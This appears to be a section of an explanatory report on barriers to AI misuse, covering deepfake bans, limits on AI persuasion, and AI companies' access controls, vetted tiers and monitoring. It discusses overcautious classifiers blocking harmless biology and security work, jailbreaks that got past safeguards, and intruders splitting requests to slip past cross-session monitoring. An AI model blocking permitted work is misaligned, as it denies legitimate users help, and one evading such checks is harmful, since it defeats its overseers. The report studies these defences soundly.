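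The study is good evidence that the new law and the closure did not deter users of these sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved to them. On one site the rise began before either event, and better AI tools could have increased deepfakes everywhere without affecting other pornography. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also saw no sign that the sites were removing images. However, their data end eight months before the 48-hour rule took effect, so the study can't show whether that rule works.

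The European Union has gone further by banning the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or put into service an AI system that creates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers providers whose systems lack adequate safeguards against such use (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

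On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Pressure on these few companies could make the apps much harder for a curious teenager to find, but it would hardly affect someone who already has a suitable model. The software behind DeepNude, an early nudify app, was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Puri notes that copies are still in use.

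It is too early to measure the ban's effect. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main constraint is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. If that is right, a legal duty could achieve more than further research.

### Persuasion and the limits on reach

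Somebody who wants to change people's minds doesn't need to collect money or use a special tool. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Puri cites an earlier experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, was more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

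People in such experiments have agreed to pay attention, but a real campaign has to find an audience, and the remaining barriers apply at that stage.

A campaign that relies on thousands of fake accounts can buy them. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, or 4 cents each, and used them to train software that recognised accounts created in the same way. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were useless on arrival, so each working one cost about 42 cents. Two weeks later only 50% were useless, and the cost had fallen to about 8 cents. Removal worked, but Twitter would have had to keep updating its detection to keep the cost up.

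Removing real people's accounts can also reduce how much misinformation others see. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that the removed accounts' followers then spread less misinformation too. The attack itself may have changed what people shared, so the removals may not explain the whole decline. In other studies that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review, banned communities carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places.

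Labels leave a message in place but add information about it, and their effect depends on what that information is. Martel and Rand (2024) found that warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told people that a policy argument came from an AI model. More than nine in ten believed the label, but the argument was just as persuasive as without it. That may be reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

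The EU now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and the last exemption, for older systems, ended on 2 December 2026. These marks can help platforms find AI-generated content, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. Marking will also do little to stop persuasion if readers find labelled arguments as convincing as unlabelled ones.

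Platforms can also slow the spread of a message. In 2020 WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, down from five, and reported a 70% drop in such forwards. Suppose 30% of recipients forward a message to as many chats as they can, and each chat has one other person in it. With a limit of five chats, each recipient leads to an average of 1.5 new ones and the message keeps spreading, while a limit of one reduces that average to 0.3 and the message dies out. But if the one chat is a group with ten other people, each recipient leads to an average of three new ones, so the limit works poorly against messages that spread through groups.

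Seeing less political content doesn't necessarily change what people believe. Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may have been too short for attitudes to shift, and their friends' feeds stayed the same.

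Even an effective barrier to persuasion can block legitimate speech, a problem that bank controls mostly avoid. Most political persuasion is legal, and a platform can't tell from an argument whether the person posting it is sincere. Rules against false accounts are easier to defend than rules against persuasive content because they target deception about who is speaking.

### Does the ranking hold?

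The evidence broadly supports the order. Bank controls are the only barriers here linked to a measured fall in the harm itself outside an experiment, and that fall is uncertain. For deepfakes, the best study found no reduction on the sites it covered. The results for persuasion are mixed. Fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines, but labelling arguments as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and removing reshared posts didn't measurably change political attitudes.

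Some of this difference comes from record-keeping. Banks count fraud losses because they have to account for the money, but nobody has a comparable count of deepfakes or of people whose minds were changed. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues notes that there is little systematic data on how common AI-generated scams and intimate images are. So a barrier against deepfakes could work reasonably well without anyone being able to show it.

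The number of remaining steps also matters less than how easily the attacker can replace what each one requires. Spam sellers needed both a web address and a bank, but only losing the bank hurt them. By that measure, each of the three categories includes some cases that are easier to disrupt and some that are harder. A nudify app that charges by card and advertises on social media depends on several companies that could cut it off, while a scammer whose victim already owns cryptocurrency may not need a bank. A campaign that needs 100,000 false accounts is easier to disrupt than a popular commentator who uses AI to write better arguments. The hardest case may be a deepfake that a teenager makes on a home computer and shows to a few classmates on a phone, because no outside company has a chance to intervene.

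## Access controls that AI companies run outside the model

Someone who uses a hosted model sends every request to the company that runs it, so the company can check who the user is, screen requests and answers, compare conversations from different days, and close the account. These controls don't apply to a teenager who makes a deepfake with a model running on a home computer.

GPT-6 Astra shows why a company might want these controls. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers would still need to catch the remaining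 requests, about one in twelve.

### One account, step by step

An intruder who wants to break into a hospital's network might open an ordinary account with an AI company and claim to be the hospital's administrator, without anyone checking the claim.

The intruder asks the model to look for flaws in some of the hospital's software, as a real administrator might. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives almost the same request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", as an example of a request whose purpose is hard to determine.

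A *classifier*, a separate program trained to recognise one kind of content, can score the request before the model answers, and another can score the answer. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, which provides evidence beyond the wording. If a score is too high, the company can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. The intruder's request gets through these checks because it looks routine.

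Over the next two weeks, the intruder makes nine more requests, each seemingly as harmless as the first. By monitoring across sessions, the company can assess all ten together. If each request has a 10% chance of raising a flag, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But a security researcher who holds 300 sessions a year, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, can expect three flags, while the intruder can expect one. If the company only counted flags, it would ban the researcher first. It can make better decisions by looking at how often an account raises flags and what its requests could accomplish together, and better ones still by knowing who the researcher is.

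If OpenAI decides that the intruder's account is higher risk, its model refuses a wider range of requests from that account and its monitoring systems take in more context. If the next requests confirm the suspicion, a company can close the account and tell the police if the case meets its threshold for doing so. It can also warn other AI companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats. A warning may help another company recognise the same person, but it can also cause a researcher wrongly banned by one company to lose access to several.

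How much a ban hinders an intruder depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If signing up takes an email address and a few minutes, the ban is a brief delay, but if it requires a government identity document, the intruder has to borrow, steal or forge one for each new account.

An identity check also does better on the test of independence than another filter would, because it doesn't rely on the conversation.

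### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. The programme relaxes safeguards for people whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked, and keeps them strict for everyone else. Its current rules set three levels of access.

| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | General models, including Astra, with standard safeguards |
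| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work, but standard safeguards on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber; a newer one, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

To get OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a check of their government ID. Since October 2026 they have also needed a physical security key, because anyone who takes over a trusted account gets all its privileges. Organisations may have to describe their security expertise and their planned work. All users must agree to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to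 test, and none may pass the access on to customers.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. These criteria leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement.

The company's own tests show how much depends on that judgement. They measured how many advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login, each model would complete, and Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives the results.

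| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95% |

An impostor gains almost nothing on requests of this kind by getting into Blue but nearly everything by getting into Red, which is a good reason to make the Red check much stricter. But the figures measure what approved users can do, not how many impostors the checks catch. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

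At first, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions even more tightly, giving only a small group of testers full access. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. OpenAI expected to extend full access to Blue members next. Its later rules still give them Astra with standard safeguards, though the company says it is working on the change.

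### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted individuals and organisations. The two are configurations of the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). The first users of the previous version, Mythos 5, were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing.

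When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. A security team flagged by mistake therefore still gets some help. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this happened on average in under 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. The average doesn't show which users were affected most. If one session in 25 concerned biology or security, a 4% rate could mean that the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions and none of the others.

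Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the model's June release had not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of request. Within weeks of the release, somebody had found a jailbreak serious enough for the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around the start of July (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026), with a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Since the earlier testing had not prevented this jailbreak, the figure for one known technique is a poor guide to how well the classifier will block the next.

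Stricter classifiers also block more legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Most of the earlier blocks had presumably affected harmless questions. It would take a separate test to establish whether the change also let dangerous questions through more often.

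Safeguards can lower a model's performance on tasks they weren't meant to block. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models carry out computer tasks. The two share the same underlying model, so paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

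### What companies report about banned users

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. The companies choose which cases to include, and outsiders can rarely check them. The reports are still the best public evidence of what happens after a company flags suspected misuse.

AI companies have sometimes detected misuse late. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, and a Chinese attacker who had used Claude for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets. In September 2025, the company detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It spent ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts as it found them, but a few break-ins had already succeeded. Goemans and colleagues use this group as an example of attackers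 who strengthen a model by building complex software around it.

These cases don't show how long detection typically takes. The reports often give the date the company noticed an account but not the date the misuse began, and they leave out users nobody has caught.

Some banned users come back. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation it called Stop News, and a year later it reported closing more of the operation's accounts. The operation had also used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, so it wasn't relying on a single provider.

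A case OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests that refusals can also move misuse elsewhere instead of stopping it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

A handful of published cases can show that displacement happens but not how often. A company usually cannot track a banned user who moves to a competitor, and it cannot see one who runs a model privately.

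### How long the lead lasts

Controls on hosted models restrict a capability only until people can get it elsewhere. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Earlier estimates of the lag were longer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives Epoch AI's 2024 estimate as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In the key update of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year and said it had shortened over time. These estimates use different methods, so they are only rough evidence of how fast the lag is shrinking.

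None of the company's controls apply once a model's weights are public. A licence can forbid misuse, but Özcan and colleagues note that such terms are hard to enforce. For example, people in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

An attacker who can pay for more computing may not have to wait for the full lag. Goemans and colleagues report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on each problem. But large models need expensive hardware that many attackers would have to rent, and the rental company could become another barrier.

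Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of check at these cloud companies: verifying customers, scanning some of their activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. But critics consider customer checks incompatible with privacy rules, a customer who runs a private model may keep its contents hidden from the cloud company, and an attacker's computing may look like anyone else's. Goemans and colleagues think the checks are most promising in combination. For instance, a company could inspect a customer's records only if a classifier flagged dangerous content while computing use spiked, and the customer had no verified purpose that explained it.

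The value of a four-month lead depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, a steady lead stays useful as long as defenders use each new model to find flaws before attackers have an equally good one. But if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the novice could get the same help from an open-weight model four months later, and it would matter little that researchers had a better one.

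Four months is long enough to install existing software patches but too short for much of the other work. After six months, Project Glasswing had led to patches for only a small share of its findings, and the American rules on DNA screening take full effect eleven months after publication. Defenders therefore need to start before a dangerous model appears and build systems they can reuse for the next one, such as automatic updates.

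They also need enough people who can use the lead. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. That could help a hospital that has nobody to act on a long list of flaws, though part of the commitment is access to OpenAI's own products.

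*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) ranks proposed measures for biology by feasibility and likely impact. Its priorities include enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, improving outbreak detection, checking the digital records behind a DNA design before anyone makes it, and adding filters to biological design software. The physical measures look like the safer choice, since *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that software safeguards meant to keep AI agents out of such tools are ineffective against today's agents.

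### Refused researchers, privacy and power

Identity checks will reject some honest people. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though they had passed the outside identity check. The researcher said Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted them immediately. Nobody has verified the story, but it is plausible because OpenAI's troubleshooting guide says support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

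After a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from some Blue members and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would get back in. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, so some defenders can't apply at all.

Explaining a rejection could help an honest applicant correct a mistake, but it could also help an impostor, which is a reason to keep the checks secret. A company could still let an independent reviewer see the file and reverse a bad decision without revealing the checks to the applicant. Rejected users keep their ordinary access, which may be enough for routine repairs but not for the advanced work that needs Red.

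Comparing a user's sessions affects the privacy of many more people than the applicants, because the company has to keep some record of those sessions. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days as a condition of use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. With earlier models, paying customers could opt out, as regulated industries often have to. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. It also says it won't train models on the data and deletes all of it after the 30 days. Those limits help, but a hospital that isn't allowed to leave patient data with an outside company may still have to use a weaker model.

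Vetting also gives AI companies power over who can do advanced security work, and these companies have commercial interests. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it profits from the applicants it accepts. OpenAI says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. An iTnews report on Fable 5 shows a different conflict of interest. Anthropic built in a hidden safeguard that makes the model less useful to anyone it detects trying to build a competing frontier model, while other safeguards tell users when they have been triggered.

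Someone has to decide who gets access to a dangerous capability, and the developer knows the model best. Özcan and colleagues propose basing decisions about releasing open-weight models on rigorous risk assessments and giving outside evaluators and standard-setters a larger role. Similar standards for vetted access would make it easier to challenge a company that favoured its customers or excluded its rivals. Governments could decide instead, as the United States did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that would give officials the same power over researchers.

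Open-weight models limit this power to deny access, whoever holds it. A researcher turned away by every company can still use one, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. But open-weight models are several months behind the best models, so the researcher has the same disadvantage that the controls are meant to impose on attackers.
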